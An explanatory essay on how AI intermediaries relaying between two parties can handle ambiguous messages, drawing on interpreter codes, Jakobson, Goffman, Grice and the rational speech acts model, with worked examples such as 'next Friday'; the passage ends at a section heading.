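# How AI intermediaries should handle ambiguity when relaying between two parties

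## Messages with more than one meaning, and what an intermediary can do with them

An intermediary is a person or an AI that carries messages between two parties who do not communicate directly. Interpreters, brokers and complaint clerks have long done this work, and AI systems now translate live conversations, carry offers in negotiations and turn customers' messages into notes for a company's staff. The speaker is the party whose message is being relayed, whether spoken or written, and the recipient is the other party. Many ordinary messages have more than one possible meaning. Two people in the same room usually clear this up between themselves, often without noticing. An intermediary has to deal with the ambiguity too, even if only by picking one meaning and continuing.

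During a medical visit, an English-speaking patient might tell a Mandarin-speaking doctor, through an AI interpreter, "My grandmother had breast cancer." Everyday Mandarin has one word for a mother's mother, *waipo*, and another for a father's mother, *nainai*. The patient hasn't said which grandmother had cancer, and the doctor will base the family history on whichever word the interpreter uses.

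Suppose a buyer asks for ten percent off and the seller answers, "That would be very difficult." The buyer could take this as a no or as an invitation to offer something in return. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) gives an example in which a manager says the same sentence as a polite refusal, but a colleague hears a request for help with the difficulty.

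In the last case, a customer complains to a shop: "I put the phone in the case you sent with it, and it broke. You could send it again." An AI enters this in the shop's complaint form, which has one box for the damaged item and another for the remedy the customer wants. It is unclear whether the phone or the case broke, and almost as unclear whether the customer is demanding a replacement or merely willing to accept one.

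### What counts as ambiguity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) defines ambiguity as a property of signs that have more than one legitimate interpretation, or reading, within a language. In everyday speech, people call many kinds of unclear messages ambiguous. The differences matter to an intermediary because what helps with one kind can be useless for another.

A vague word such as "bald" has one meaning with borderline cases, while an ambiguous word such as "bat" has separate meanings. Kennedy's *Ambiguity and vagueness* also treats the two as distinct kinds of uncertainty. Abbaschian gives a borderline example from clinical practice. One clinician tells another that a patient has "some abdominal discomfort", meaning moderate pain and a suspected internal bleed, and the colleague pictures routine soreness after surgery. Abbaschian counts the word "some" as a contributing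 ambiguity, but on the Encyclopedia's stricter division it looks more like vagueness. An intermediary therefore cannot list two or three possible meanings of "some" and can only ask how much discomfort the clinician means.

A message can also be clear but leave out information. For example, a man with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto might say he will visit "one of my sisters" without saying which. Likewise, the patient's "my grandmother" is not ambiguous in English. The intermediary has to choose only when translating it into Mandarin, which has separate words for maternal and paternal grandmothers.

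Language models seem to represent ambiguous words differently from broad ones. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) trained models on text containing made-up words, some with two unrelated meanings and some that were broader terms for several things. The models' internal representations settled on a meaning for the ambiguous words, while those of the broad words stayed broad as the models generated text. Because the study used invented vocabulary, it doesn't show how a deployed translation system handles a word like "grandmother" in a real customer's message.

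Mishearing creates doubt about which words the speaker used, before any question of what they meant. Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Interpreting*, give the example of an interpreter who tells the audience, "Speaker may have said 'revenue'." A clean recording would remove that doubt, but it would not settle what a speaker means by "That would be very difficult."

Ambiguity is also different from misunderstanding, which is what may come of it. Abbaschian treats ambiguity as a property of the message and misunderstanding as an outcome, and writes the condition for the outcome as

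$$d(M,\widehat{M}) \geq \tau$$

where $M$ is the meaning the speaker sought to communicate, $\widehat{M}$ the meaning the listener arrived at, $d$ some measure of the distance between them, and $\tau$ the point at which the difference becomes material. "Material" means that the listener would act differently, commit to something different or draw a different conclusion. Abbaschian leaves $d$ unspecified, so this is a way of stating the idea more than a way of measuring anything. The idea is a useful one, though. At Tenerife in 1977 a captain radioed in fog that his aircraft was now at takeoff, meaning that it had begun its roll. The controller took this as a report of position, and 583 people died in the collision that followed.

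Most ambiguities fall well below that threshold. The Encyclopedia's example is "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds", which on one reading means that the same person is in every accident, but nobody hears it that way. An intermediary that stopped for every sentence with two grammatical readings would make conversation impractical. Ambiguity matters when the speaker could plausibly have meant either thing and the recipient would act differently depending on which.

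### Where the second reading comes from

A single word can make a message ambiguous. If a customer writes that "there is a problem with the charge" on a new phone, the problem may be with the battery or the bill.

Sometimes the words of a message are clear, but what they refer to is not. Abbaschian gives the example of a recorded conversation in which a mother asks Claire to "switch that off". The mother means the television, but Claire thinks she means the oven alarm. The mother corrects the misunderstanding in her next turn, which she can do because she is present.

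Sentence structure can also make a message ambiguous. *TRIAD* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on ambiguity, uses the old classroom sentence "I saw the man with the telescope", in which either the speaker or the man may have the telescope. Such ambiguities are common in commerce. For example, a shop that promises to "refund damaged phones and cases" may or may not be promising to refund an undamaged case.

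The hardest kind of ambiguity for a relay is probably ambiguity of force, where it is unclear what the speaker is doing by saying the words. "You could send it again" might be an offer ("that would settle it for me") or a polite demand. The Encyclopedia gives the example "Can you pick me up later?", which can be a question, a request or both. Each word has the same meaning either way, so the listener has to rely on tone, the history between the two parties and local habits of politeness. An AI tends to lose much of this when it condenses the message into a line of text.

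### When the target language forces a choice

The linguist Roman Jakobson argued in *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959) that languages differ mainly in what they *must* convey. His example is "I hired a worker", which doesn't specify whether the hiring was completed or whether the worker was a man or a woman. Someone translating it into Russian has to know both, because the Russian verb and noun each have two forms and the translator must choose one of each. When the target language has no neutral form, the intermediary must either add something the speaker did not say or find another way to put it.

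Many languages also require a choice about politeness. English "you" becomes *tu* or *vous* in French, so an interpreter who relays a patient's question to a doctor has to decide how formal the patient is being. Some languages have one form for exactly two things and another for more than two, so "She has brothers" can't be translated into them directly. Jakobson wrote that the translator can either choose one or leave the decision to the listener with "She has either two or more than two brothers." The translator can also ask the speaker, but Jakobson noted that an English speaker might find a question about the worker's sex irrelevant or indiscreet.

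Translating into Russian also loses information. The Russian version does not distinguish "hired" from "have hired", or "a worker" from "the worker". Jakobson warned that an isolated sentence translated back and forth often enough could lose its original content entirely. He added that less is lost when the context is richer.

Miao, Zhu and Jiang (2026), in *Provenance Loss and Repair in Multilingual Compaction*, tested five current models in a setting very close to the complaint case. A model turns an English support or scheduling message into a note in Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese or Mandarin, and the system then discards the original. Where the customer had left a detail open, the models committed to one form in 52.5 percent of notes and wrote both forms in only 4.9 percent. For example, "I was exhausted" became either *agotado* or *agotada*, which specifies the customer's gender.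 The researchers found no such bias in Japanese, where honorifics can mark seniority but don't have to, so the problem does seem to come from grammar that requires a choice. The guesses are also uneven, since the two translation models that *ConGA* (2026) examines mostly default to the masculine when the English gives no clue.

A forced choice also obscures information the speaker did give. Someone who reads *agotada* in a note cannot tell whether the customer mentioned being a woman or the intermediary just had to pick a gendered ending in Spanish. In Miao and colleagues' question-answering test, models recovered 90 percent of the details customers had stated when they had the original message, but 34 percent when they had only the note.

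Rephrasing avoids some of this. A translator can write *agotado/a*, or use an expression that doesn't mark gender, such as *sin fuerzas* ("without strength"). But an intermediary that uses neutral wording everywhere loses details that people did state. The models rarely guessed which side of the family a grandparent or uncle was on, and used more general words instead. They also used those words for 132 of the 180 relatives whom customers had explicitly placed on the father's side, and later readers recovered the fact from only 7 of those notes.

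Answer formats, like grammar, can force a choice. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave thirteen models the same input and changed only the format of the answer. In free text, GPT-5.5 answered honestly. When the format had a required field for the customer's sentiment, the same model invented a value 40 times out of 40. Adding an explicit "insufficient evidence" option helped only the frontier models, and all nine open-weight models ignored it. The "damaged item" box on the shop's complaint form forces a choice on an AI much as Russian gender does on a translator, but the company could redesign the box.

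### An unclear instruction and an unclear message

Much of the research on AI and ambiguity concerns requests that people make to the AI itself. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), for instance, distinguishes questions that lack a necessary detail from questions whose words could refer to several things. The question in its title is an example, since there is more than one championship. If a chatbot answers about the wrong one, the person who asked will often notice, because they know which one they meant.

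A message for someone else lacks that check. Suppose a seller types to a negotiating agent, "Offer them the usual discount." If the agent doesn't know which discount is usual, it can ask the seller. Now suppose the seller types, "Tell them that would be very difficult." The instruction is clear, but the words the agent has to relay are ambiguous. It is up to the seller what they mean, but the buyer has to act on them and usually sees only the agent's version, with no original to compare it with. Jakobson called translation a kind of reported speech, and the description fits here because the recipient gets someone else's account of what the speaker said.

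People catch many of these problems in direct conversation. Abbaschian cites research finding that they start a repair, a brief exchange to fix a misunderstanding, about once every 1.4 minutes. He argues that an AI relaying between two others removes these repairs entirely, because nobody in the chain is in a position to notice an earlier divergence. He infers this from evidence about people and says he has not observed it in deployed systems. In his opening scenario, a head of state asks an AI assistant to write to a defence ministry but doesn't say whether the action is to be prepared or carried out. The assistant picks the more serious reading. The ministry's own AI parses the letter as an order, and the minister, reading a summary with no hedges, infers urgency. The relayed message looks definite, although the original instruction was unclear and one question to the head of state would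 have settled it.

A recipient can question the intermediary about a message. *In the Middle, Not on Top* (2026), a study of an AI placed between patients and clinicians, reports that patients felt safer asking the AI "too basic" questions than asking the clinician. The study also warns that this gives the AI framing power. A patient who asks the AI what the clinician meant may only get the AI's own interpretation again.

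### Four ways to relay "next Friday"

On Monday 7 December, a supplier writes to a buyer through an AI intermediary, "We'll deliver next Friday." That could mean 11 December or 18 December.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Schedulers stumble over what 'next' week means* traces the split to two ways of counting. Some people count from today, so "next Friday" is the first Friday to come. Others count from the current week and call the 11th "this Friday". The first habit is more common in southern England and the second in Scotland, Northern Ireland and much of the United States, but speakers differ even within a region, so knowing the date of the message doesn't settle which Friday the sender means.

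People are similarly divided over weekends. YouGov's *Younger Britons back 'this weekend', but older folks prefer 'next weekend'* reports a poll taken on a Monday and Tuesday in September, in which 56 percent of Britons called the coming weekend "next weekend" and 40 percent called it "this weekend". *See you next Tuesday*, a student thesis by Wohlin (2019), found that people disagreed most about "next" plus a weekday when the nearer possible day was three or four days away, as the supplier's Friday is.

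The intermediary has four options.

| Option | What the intermediary does | What the buyer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Silent resolution | Chooses one reading and tells neither party that there was a choice | "We'll deliver on Friday 11 December." |
| Flagging | Relays the message with a sign that its meaning is uncertain, or with the alternatives | "We'll deliver next Friday." [Relay's note: this could mean 11 or 18 December.] |
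| Asking | Puts the question to the supplier before relaying anything | Nothing at first. After the supplier replies: "We'll deliver on Friday 18 December." |
| Keeping the ambiguity | Uses words that leave the same readings open | "We'll deliver next Friday." |

If the AI resolves the ambiguity silently, the buyer gets a definite promise that looks exactly as it would if the supplier had named the date. The supplier doesn't know that the buyer was given a date. The same thing happens when the AI never notices the second reading, so nobody on the outside can tell whether it missed the ambiguity or guessed deliberately.

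The intermediary can flag the ambiguity in more or less detail, either by giving both possible dates or by saying only that the date is unclear. Either way, the buyer has to be able to tell the intermediary's words from the supplier's, or the doubt will look like the supplier's own.

Asking is the only one of the four options in which the supplier learns that the phrase was unclear. The buyer sees only a plain date, somewhat later, and may never find out. If the supplier doesn't answer, the intermediary still has to deliver the message using another option.

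An intermediary can easily keep the ambiguity between two English speakers, but if the buyer speaks another language, that language must happen to have a phrase with the same two readings. If it doesn't, the intermediary might try Jakobson's solution and write "on Friday 11 or Friday 18 December". This changes the message slightly, because it makes the supplier sound undecided when the supplier probably had one date firmly in mind. "By Friday 18 December" is compatible with both readings, but it gives the supplier the later deadline, so in effect it silently resolves the ambiguity.

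With the original wording, the buyer may also settle on one date without noticing that the message could mean another. Michigan Public (2017) describes how Toby arranged to take Phyllis out "next Sunday", and she was ready a week before he planned to come. They sorted it out because she could phone him when he didn't appear and ask what had happened.

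## What it means to relay someone faithfully

A relayed message is faithful to the extent that it conveys what the speaker conveyed, without adding, dropping or changing anything. An intermediary can be faithful to the speaker's words, to the meaning of those words, or to what the speaker intended to get across, and these sometimes require different messages.

An idiom means something other than its literal words. Italians wish each other luck by saying *in bocca al lupo*, "in the wolf's mouth", which *Bridging the Usability Gap* (Fantinuoli, 2026) translates as "Good luck". When someone makes a slip of the tongue, what they say differs from what they meant to say. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, a speaker says how exciting it is to be in Paris and adds that Aachen is such a nice city. The sentence about Aachen has a clear meaning, but the speaker was trying to praise Paris.

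Suppose an Italian manager writes to a colleague, "*In bocca al lupo* for Tuesday's presentation", but the presentation is on Thursday. An intermediary could produce three different English versions.

| Faithful to | What the colleague receives |
|---|---|
| The words | "In the wolf's mouth for Tuesday's presentation." |
| The meaning | "Good luck with Tuesday's presentation." |
| The intention | "Good luck with Thursday's presentation." |

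Hardly anyone defends faithfulness to the words alone. Courts are strict about accuracy, yet Indiana Courts tell interpreters that a literal version is inappropriate when it distorts the meaning. The American Translators Association's *Human vs. Machine Interpreting Today* (2024) notes that a Spanish-speaking patient who says *mano* may mean the whole arm, so a machine that translates it as "hand" could lead the doctor to examine the wrong place.

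The current disagreement is over whether to relay a speaker's meaning or intention. Sperber and colleagues favor intention, drawing on Roderick Jones, who wrote a well-known handbook for conference interpreters. Jones's general rule is that interpreters should say what the speaker would have said if the speaker had been fluent in the target language.

This rule helps with idioms but not with ambiguous messages. A patient fluent in Mandarin would have said *waipo* or *nainai*, so an interpreter who follows the rule has to know which grandmother had cancer, and can't learn that from the rule. The rule also doesn't settle whether to keep or correct a slip, since a speaker with perfect French could have said "Aachen" by mistake in French too.

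Relaying a speaker's intention also makes it easier for the intermediary to be wrong. Sperber and colleagues give the example of someone who is asked, "Are you coming to the party?" and answers, "I have to work." They consider it good practice for the interpreter to say, "No, I have to work." The added "no" is probably right. But an interpreter who treats the seller's "That would be very difficult" the same way will tell the buyer "No", and if the seller was hoping for a better offer, the interpreter has discouraged one. It seems safest to aim for the intention but stay close to the meaning wherever the intention is in doubt.

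### The conduit model and Wadensjö's objection

On the conduit model, an interpreter changes the language of a message and contributes nothing else. The U.S. Courts' *Standards for Performance and Professional Responsibility for Contract Court Interpreters* come close to this model. Interpreters in the federal courts must preserve what the speaker said without altering, omitting or adding anything, "and without explanation".

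A court would want this because a jury may have to decide whether a witness is being evasive, and it can't do so if the interpreter has tidied up the answers. The California Judicial Council's *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (2025) reminds interpreters that everyone from the judge to the victim will have "only your interpretation to rely on".

Cecilia Wadensjö challenged the conduit model in *Interpreting as Interaction* (1998), after studying recordings of interpreted conversations between Russian speakers and Swedish officials and health workers. She argued that interpreters relay talk and coordinate it at the same time. Some coordination is obvious, as when an interpreter asks a patient to explain a word or tells a doctor to wait. Some goes unnoticed, as when an interpreter ends someone's turn by starting to speak, or settles who talks next by the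 way they finish, which happens often. Wadensjö also found that interpreters leave some remarks untranslated and say things that correspond to nothing either party said.

A defender of the conduit model can reply that this evidence shows what interpreters do, not what they ought to do. That is a fair reply to some of the evidence, since an interpreter who drops a remark may simply have made a mistake. But it fails for turn-taking, because nobody can interpret a conversation without affecting who speaks when. California's courts also accept that interpreters sometimes speak for themselves, since court rules require them to refer to themselves as "the interpreter" when they do. The disagreement is therefore about how much interpreters should contribute and how openly.

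Fantinuoli wants machines to contribute more, by asking for repetition, signalling that they may have misheard and repairing misunderstandings. Current systems do almost none of this. When the input is unclear, they usually produce the most probable output without telling the listener that it is uncertain. They are choosing between readings all the time, though they look like perfect conduits because they never interrupt or mention themselves. The models in Miao and colleagues' study, for example, gave customers a gender that the customers had not mentioned.

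### Whose words they are

In *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman split the idea of a speaker into three roles. The animator voices the words, the author composes them, and the principal is the person they commit. When a press secretary reads out a statement that an aide wrote for the president, the secretary is the animator, the aide is the author and the president is the principal. Writers on AI use "principal" to mean the person or organisation on whose behalf a system acts, so it is clearer to call Goffman's third role the committed party.

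When an interpreter says "I have had this pain since Monday," the interpreter chooses the English words and says them, but everyone in the room understands that the patient is making the claim. Speaking in the first person works well as long as everyone can tell when the interpreter switches from speaking for the patient to speaking for himself or herself.

Goffman's roles help explain what is wrong with some silent resolutions. When the AI changes the supplier's "next Friday" to "Friday 11 December", it has written the date, but the supplier is committed to it. If the supplier meant the 18th, the buyer will hold the supplier to a promise the AI made up. If the AI asks first, the supplier chooses the date and is rightly committed to it. If the AI flags the doubt in its own name, it is the author of the note and is answerable for it.

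Sperber and colleagues suggest that a machine could clone each speaker's voice so that listeners know which speaker it is translating. But if the machine gave a warning of its own, such as "this could mean 11 or 18 December", in the supplier's cloned voice, it would sound like the supplier hesitating. The system therefore needs to give its own remarks in a separate voice or show them on a screen.

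### What Jones tells interpreters to do when in doubt

Sperber and colleagues borrow Jones's sequence of steps for an interpreter who is unsure of something. The steps are meant to keep the listeners' trust, and they rule out guessing. The supplier's "next Friday", written on Monday 7 December, is a good test of them.

The interpreter first aims for a perfect rendering. For an AI relaying the supplier's message, this means looking for anything that settles the date. If the supplier wrote earlier that the goods would leave the factory on the 15th, then only the 18th is possible, and the AI can relay that date with confidence.

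If nothing settles the ambiguity, the next step depends on how much the detail matters. For a minor detail, the interpreter simplifies or generalises. The AI could write "We'll deliver within the next two weeks", which is true on either reading and good enough if the buyer is restocking printer paper. Generalising is different from keeping the ambiguity, because the new wording also allows a Wednesday, and the buyer doesn't learn that the supplier named a day.

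If the detail is important, the interpreter asks the speaker, or admits failure when asking is impossible. Similarly, if the buyer has hired a crane for the 11th, the AI should ask the supplier which Friday they mean. If the supplier has gone home, the AI should tell the buyer that the supplier mentioned a Friday but didn't make clear which one. Jones's interpreters can usually ask only in consecutive mode, where they take turns with the speaker. An interpreter working simultaneously from a booth has to keep going. An AI that relays written messages can ask more easily than either, because it can hold one message back without stopping a speech.

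Finally, if failures become too frequent, the interpreter warns the audience or refuses to continue until conditions improve. Jones had problems like bad acoustics in mind, so this step applies less directly to ambiguous wording such as "next Friday", which better equipment can't clarify. But if half the supplier's messages contain dates that could mean two things, the AI can reasonably tell both parties and ask the supplier to write calendar dates from then on.

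The sequence has two weak points as a guide for AI. It begins when the interpreter feels unsure, so it doesn't help an intermediary that never noticed the second reading. An interpreter who grew up saying "this Friday" for the 11th may hear "next Friday" as the 18th and feel no doubt. The sequence also depends on telling minor details from important ones, but the AI may not know about the crane, and the supplier may not either.

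Fantinuoli sketches a similar approach for machines, written as an instruction to a language model. If the system's confidence in its speech recognition falls below 0.75, or its estimate of the translation's quality falls below 0.6, it should paraphrase cautiously and add a short hedge such as "approximately", or leave out the doubtful part. Fantinuoli presents this as an illustration, and developers would have to calibrate the thresholds for each use. The approach is still worse than Jones's, because listeners will naturally take "approximately" for the speaker's own hedge and won't know when something has been left out. The scores may not reveal the ambiguity in "next Friday" either, since a system can recognise both words perfectly and translate them into a fluent phrase that has only one of the two meanings.

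### What the interpreters' codes require

Interpreters in different settings work under different codes. In American hospitals, the main ones come from the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC). The council developed its *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005) after a survey of 632 interpreters and 141 other people. It is replacing these standards, and the new code was still a draft in July 2026. NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples* shows how the draft would work in practice. Conference interpreters have a code from their international association, AIIC, but much of the practical advice on doubtful passages comes from handbooks such as Jones's.

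| | Medical | Court | Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unclear message | Ask the speaker | Take the problem to the court | Ask if possible, otherwise admit failure |
| The interpreter's own remarks | Make clear that the interpreter is speaking | Say "the interpreter", in the third person | Admit uncertainty openly |
| Who hears about the problem | Everyone present | The judge, an attorney or the court reporter | The speaker or the audience |
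| A speaker's apparent slip | Check what the speaker meant | Interpret it as spoken | Correct it silently or signal doubt |

Medical interpreters have the most freedom to ask. Under the draft, they should ask whenever a word's meaning in context is unclear. In one of the council's scenarios, a clinician at a family meeting about a dying patient says "comfort measures only". The interpreter asks whether this means stopping treatment aimed at a cure, starting hospice care or concentrating on pain relief, because the family will hear very different things depending on the answer.

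The council also wants interpreters to ask for clarification openly. The 2005 standards give them a sentence to say to everyone present, which begins "I, the interpreter, did not understand" and then announces the question. Under the draft, interpreters must also make sure all participants know what was said in any side conversation. An AI that privately asks the supplier "Which Friday?" and then sends the buyer only the date would break this rule, even if the date is correct.

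Under the draft, interpreters should also notice when something they hear later shows that an earlier word choice was wrong, and correct it openly. An interpreter who guessed *nainai* and then hears the patient mention "my mum's mother" should tell the doctor that the earlier word was a mistake.

Court interpreters have to be more careful about whom they talk to. In California, they may never address a witness directly, because this causes confusion and may look like bias. They must instead address the judge, an attorney or the court reporter. In Indiana, an interpreter should ask the court's permission before explaining a phrase that has no equivalent or a misunderstanding that only the interpreter can clear up. U.S. Courts require interpreters to correct their own errors and to tell the judicial authority if they have any doubts about their ability to do the job.

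The difference makes sense given each setting's purpose. A doctor and a patient both want the patient to get better, so a question that clarifies a symptom helps them both. In a trial the two sides want opposite things, and if the interpreter asks a witness "Do you mean the first time or the second?", the witness may learn from the question which answer matters.

Under AIIC's *Code of professional ethics*, members should request a briefing whenever appropriate. A briefing resolves some ambiguities before anyone speaks. Members also must not take on other duties at a conference where they are interpreting. According to a U.S. Courts glossary, conference interpreters, unlike court interpreters, often make "necessary adjustments to the speech".

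Viezzi, in *Rules of Professional Conduct*, argues that interpreting is fundamentally the same activity in all these settings. The medical and court codes both require that listeners be able to tell the interpreter's words from the speaker's. But they differ on whether the interpreter should intervene and whose permission to get. An AI that carries offers between a buyer and a seller can't simply copy either code, because the parties have opposed interests, as in court, but there is no judge the AI could take the problem to.

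The medical code is also becoming less of a rulebook. In its *Introduction to the Revised Code*, NCIHC tells interpreters to judge each situation by its context and likely outcome, and warns them against blindly obeying rigid rules. This approach relies heavily on the interpreter's judgement, so it would be harder to check in an AI than a plain rule such as "tell both parties whenever you ask one of them something".

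### When the speaker makes a slip

The codes conflict most sharply over slips. Jones advises interpreters not to translate an obvious slip as it stands, because the audience may blame the interpreter and stop trusting the interpretation. The interpreter can correct it silently or express uncertainty without embarrassing the speaker. Fantinuoli says professionals routinely correct slips silently. Sperber and colleagues give the example of an interpreter who changes "million" to "billion" when the context makes the right figure clear.

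Jones lets interpreters change only what the speaker didn't intend. They may tone down a rude remark that the speaker regrets at once, but they must relay deliberate rudeness, bad arguments and lies unchanged.

Indiana's interpreters, by contrast, must interpret even apparent misstatements. The medical draft takes a middle course for people speaking in their second language. An interpreter who suspects that such a speaker said the wrong thing can translate it back to the speaker and check. Sperber and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting researchers disagree about how eager interpreters should be to correct errors.

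Whether an interpreter should correct an apparent slip depends largely on how sure they can be that it was one. A speaker who says "Wednes- uh, Thursday" has already made the correction, and outside a courtroom little is lost if the interpreter just says "Thursday". In court, a cross-examining lawyer may need the jury to hear the misstatement. If a seller who has asked for 50 dollars a unit all week then writes "15", it is probably a typing error, but it could be a real offer to clear old stock. In that case, an AI that changes it back to 50 hides the best price the buyer was going to get.

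Sperber and colleagues ask whether people would want silent correction from a machine at all. They suggest that users might accept it only from a human interpreter, or only if the machine showed the correction on a screen, in which case it would no longer be silent.

There is a reasonable case for letting machines correct a speaker's slips, as human interpreters may. A listener who hears "Aachen" in the middle of a speech about Paris will probably blame the translation, especially if a machine produced it. Fantinuoli (2025), in *Interpreting without intelligence*, argues that comparing machines and human interpreters by what they achieve is more useful than comparing them by how they achieve it. On that view, a machine that recognised slips as reliably as a good interpreter should not be forbidden to correct them just because it works differently inside. Machines currently tend to leave slips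 uncorrected, but this is not a considered policy. The ATA committee observed in 2024 that correcting a speaker's error would count against a system under its own accuracy metric.

One argument for a different rule for machines is that listeners can't easily check their corrections. If a machine relays "Paris" where the speaker said "Aachen", a bilingual listener can't tell whether it corrected a slip or misheard the word. Human interpreters present the same problem, but people can ask them afterwards, and they are bound by a professional code. A machine's errors can also affect more people. An interpreter who corrects too eagerly spoils a few meetings, while a widely used system with the same fault would alter prices and dates in every conversation it handled.

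Another objection is that silent correction takes away some of the speaker's control over the message, since the speaker doesn't get to decide what the corrected message should be. Garcia Beyaert et al. (2015), in *Ethics and Standards*, use the term communicative autonomy for each party's ability to be responsible for, and in control of, its own communication. But this objection applies just as much to human interpreters, so it gives no reason to treat machines differently.

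The best reason for a stricter rule is that machines can point out a correction with less disruption. A human interpreter who stops to explain a slip holds up the speech and may embarrass the speaker in front of an audience. A machine can keep translating while it shows "speaker said Aachen" in small type. When it relays written messages, it can privately ask the seller whether 15 was meant to be 50 before the buyer sees anything. So a machine should check a doubtful price, date or dose with the speaker when there is time, and show its correction when there isn't. It can still shorten "Wednes- uh, Thursday" to "Thursday" without comment.

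We don't know whether users would prefer this, and a survey alone might not tell us. Sperber and colleagues mention an older experiment in which listeners expressed no particular preference for natural intonation in interpreted speech but understood noticeably more when they heard it. A study of corrections would likewise have to test whether people catch the machine's mistakes, as well as ask which version they like.

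## How people and models infer what a speaker meant

An intermediary has to infer what a speaker intends before relaying it, because people routinely mean more than they say. Suppose a factory manager writes to a customer through an AI, "Some of the units failed." The customer will probably conclude that the others passed, but the manager didn't write that, and the sentence would still be true if every unit had failed. The customer reaches this conclusion by pragmatic inference, which means working out what a speaker means from the words, the context and the speaker's likely aims.

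### Grice's account of implicature

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic explanation of how people infer what a speaker meant in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He proposed that people in a conversation cooperate and expect each other to do so. *Changing Ideas about Reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) sums up the four maxims he thought speakers follow: be informative but not too informative, have evidence for what you say, be relevant, and be orderly.

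The customer can reason from these maxims. "All" would have been as short as "some" and more informative. The manager has presumably checked the units and knows that the customer cares how many failed. If they had all failed, the manager would have written "all", so the customer can conclude that they didn't all fail. Grice used the term "implicature" for a conclusion like this, which a speaker conveys without saying it.

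The reasoning only works if the manager has checked every unit. A manager who has opened three boxes out of forty and found three broken units might also write "Some of the units failed" without knowing whether the rest work. An intermediary that relays this as "some but not all" adds a claim that some units passed, which the manager has no evidence for.

Speakers can also cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. An hour later the manager could add, "In fact, they all did," and this would only add information to the original message. If the customer had instead been told "some but not all", the manager would seem to be changing the story, and the customer might wonder what else the manager got wrong.

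"Some" suggests "not all" in most conversations, but many implicatures arise only in a particular context. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who answers "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves", meaning no. Someone who sees only the answer learns only that the person wore gloves. An AI that files a customer's messages one at a time could easily lose these implicatures.

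### The rational speech acts model

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman expressed Grice's reasoning mathematically in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012). In their rational speech acts model, a listener reasons about a speaker who reasons about a simpler listener. The model is usually written as three formulas.

The simpler listener takes words literally:

$$L_0(s\mid u)\propto [\![u]\!](s)\,P(s)$$

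Here $s$ is a possible state of the world, $u$ is an utterance, and $L_0(s\mid u)$ is the probability that the literal listener gives to $s$ after hearing $u$. The term $[\![u]\!](s)$ is 1 if $u$ is true in $s$ and 0 if it is false. The prior, $P(s)$, is how probable $s$ seemed before anyone spoke. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so one calculates the right-hand side for every state and then scales the results to add up to 1.

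The speaker chooses words with this listener in mind:

$$S_1(u\mid s)\propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(s\mid u)-C(u)]\big)$$

$S_1(u\mid s)$ is the probability that a speaker who knows the state $s$ chooses the utterance $u$. $C(u)$ is the penalty for using that utterance, such as for the effort of a long sentence. The rationality parameter $\alpha$ controls how strongly the speaker prefers the best utterance, from picking at random at zero to almost always picking the best one at high values.

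Finally, the pragmatic listener works backwards from the speaker's choice:

$$L_1(s\mid u)\propto S_1(u\mid s)\,P(s)$$

$L_1(s\mid u)$ is the probability this listener gives to the state $s$ after hearing the words $u$. It is high when a speaker in that state would have been likely to choose those words.

The factory example can be modeled with two states, "some but not all failed" and "all failed", and two utterances, "some" and "all". If the cost is zero and $\alpha$ is 1, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so the speaker chooses each utterance in proportion to $L_0(s\mid u)$.

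Suppose the customer starts out thinking the two states equally likely. "Some" is true in both, so a literal listener who hears it stays at 0.5 for each. "All" is true only if every unit failed, so it takes a literal listener to 1 for that state. A manager who knows that only part of the batch failed can't truthfully write "all" and writes "some" with probability 1. A manager who knows that everything failed compares 0.5 for "some" with 1 for "all", and so writes "some" with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third. The customer who reads "some" arrives at

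$$L_1(\text{not all}\mid\text{some})=\frac{1\times 0.5}{1\times 0.5+\tfrac13\times 0.5}=0.75$$

Now suppose the customer has heard that the whole batch contains a faulty part, and starts at 0.8 for "all failed". A literal listener with this prior stays at 0.8 after hearing "some". A manager who knows that everything failed therefore has less reason to avoid the word, and writes it with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 1), or about 0.444. The customer arrives at

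$$L_1(\text{not all}\mid\text{some})=\frac{1\times 0.2}{1\times 0.2+0.444\times 0.8}=0.36$$

The message still raised this customer's probability of "not all" from 0.2 to 0.36, but the customer continues to think the whole batch probably failed.

The two customers read the same sentence and reasoned in the same way, but reached opposite conclusions because they started with different information. If an intermediary writes "some but not all of the units failed", it replaces both customers' inferences with its own. The second customer, who had good reason to suspect the remaining units, now believes the manager has ruled that suspicion out and may install them. The intermediary can avoid this by keeping the manager's original word, "some".

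The figures depend on the settings. With $\alpha$ at 4 instead of 1, the first customer would reach 0.94. Real listeners also consider more than two states, and real speakers choose from more than two words. The model is more useful for showing what an inference depends on than for predicting what a particular customer will believe.

### When the two parties differ in directness

Leaving the inference to the recipient can also go wrong, because the recipient may have the wrong idea of how the speaker talks. For example, a seller might answer a request for a discount with "That would be very difficult." In a place where sellers dislike saying no, 60 percent of those who mean to refuse might use this phrase, along with 20 percent of those who are open to an offer. If refusal and openness are equally likely beforehand, the phrase makes a refusal 75 percent likely (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2)). In a place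 where most sellers refuse directly, only 10 percent of those who mean to refuse might use it. If 20 percent of the open sellers still use it, the phrase makes a refusal only 33 percent likely.

These percentages are invented, but the problem is real. A buyer from the second place will think a seller from the first is open to bargaining. An accurate translation doesn't prevent this, since the buyer already understands every word. The intermediary might help by relaying the sentence as it stands and adding, in its own name, that the seller may be declining politely. To do this well, it needs information about the habits of this seller, or at least of this trade. The seller's nationality is weak evidence, since many people in indirect cultures are blunt in business emails.

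### Common ground

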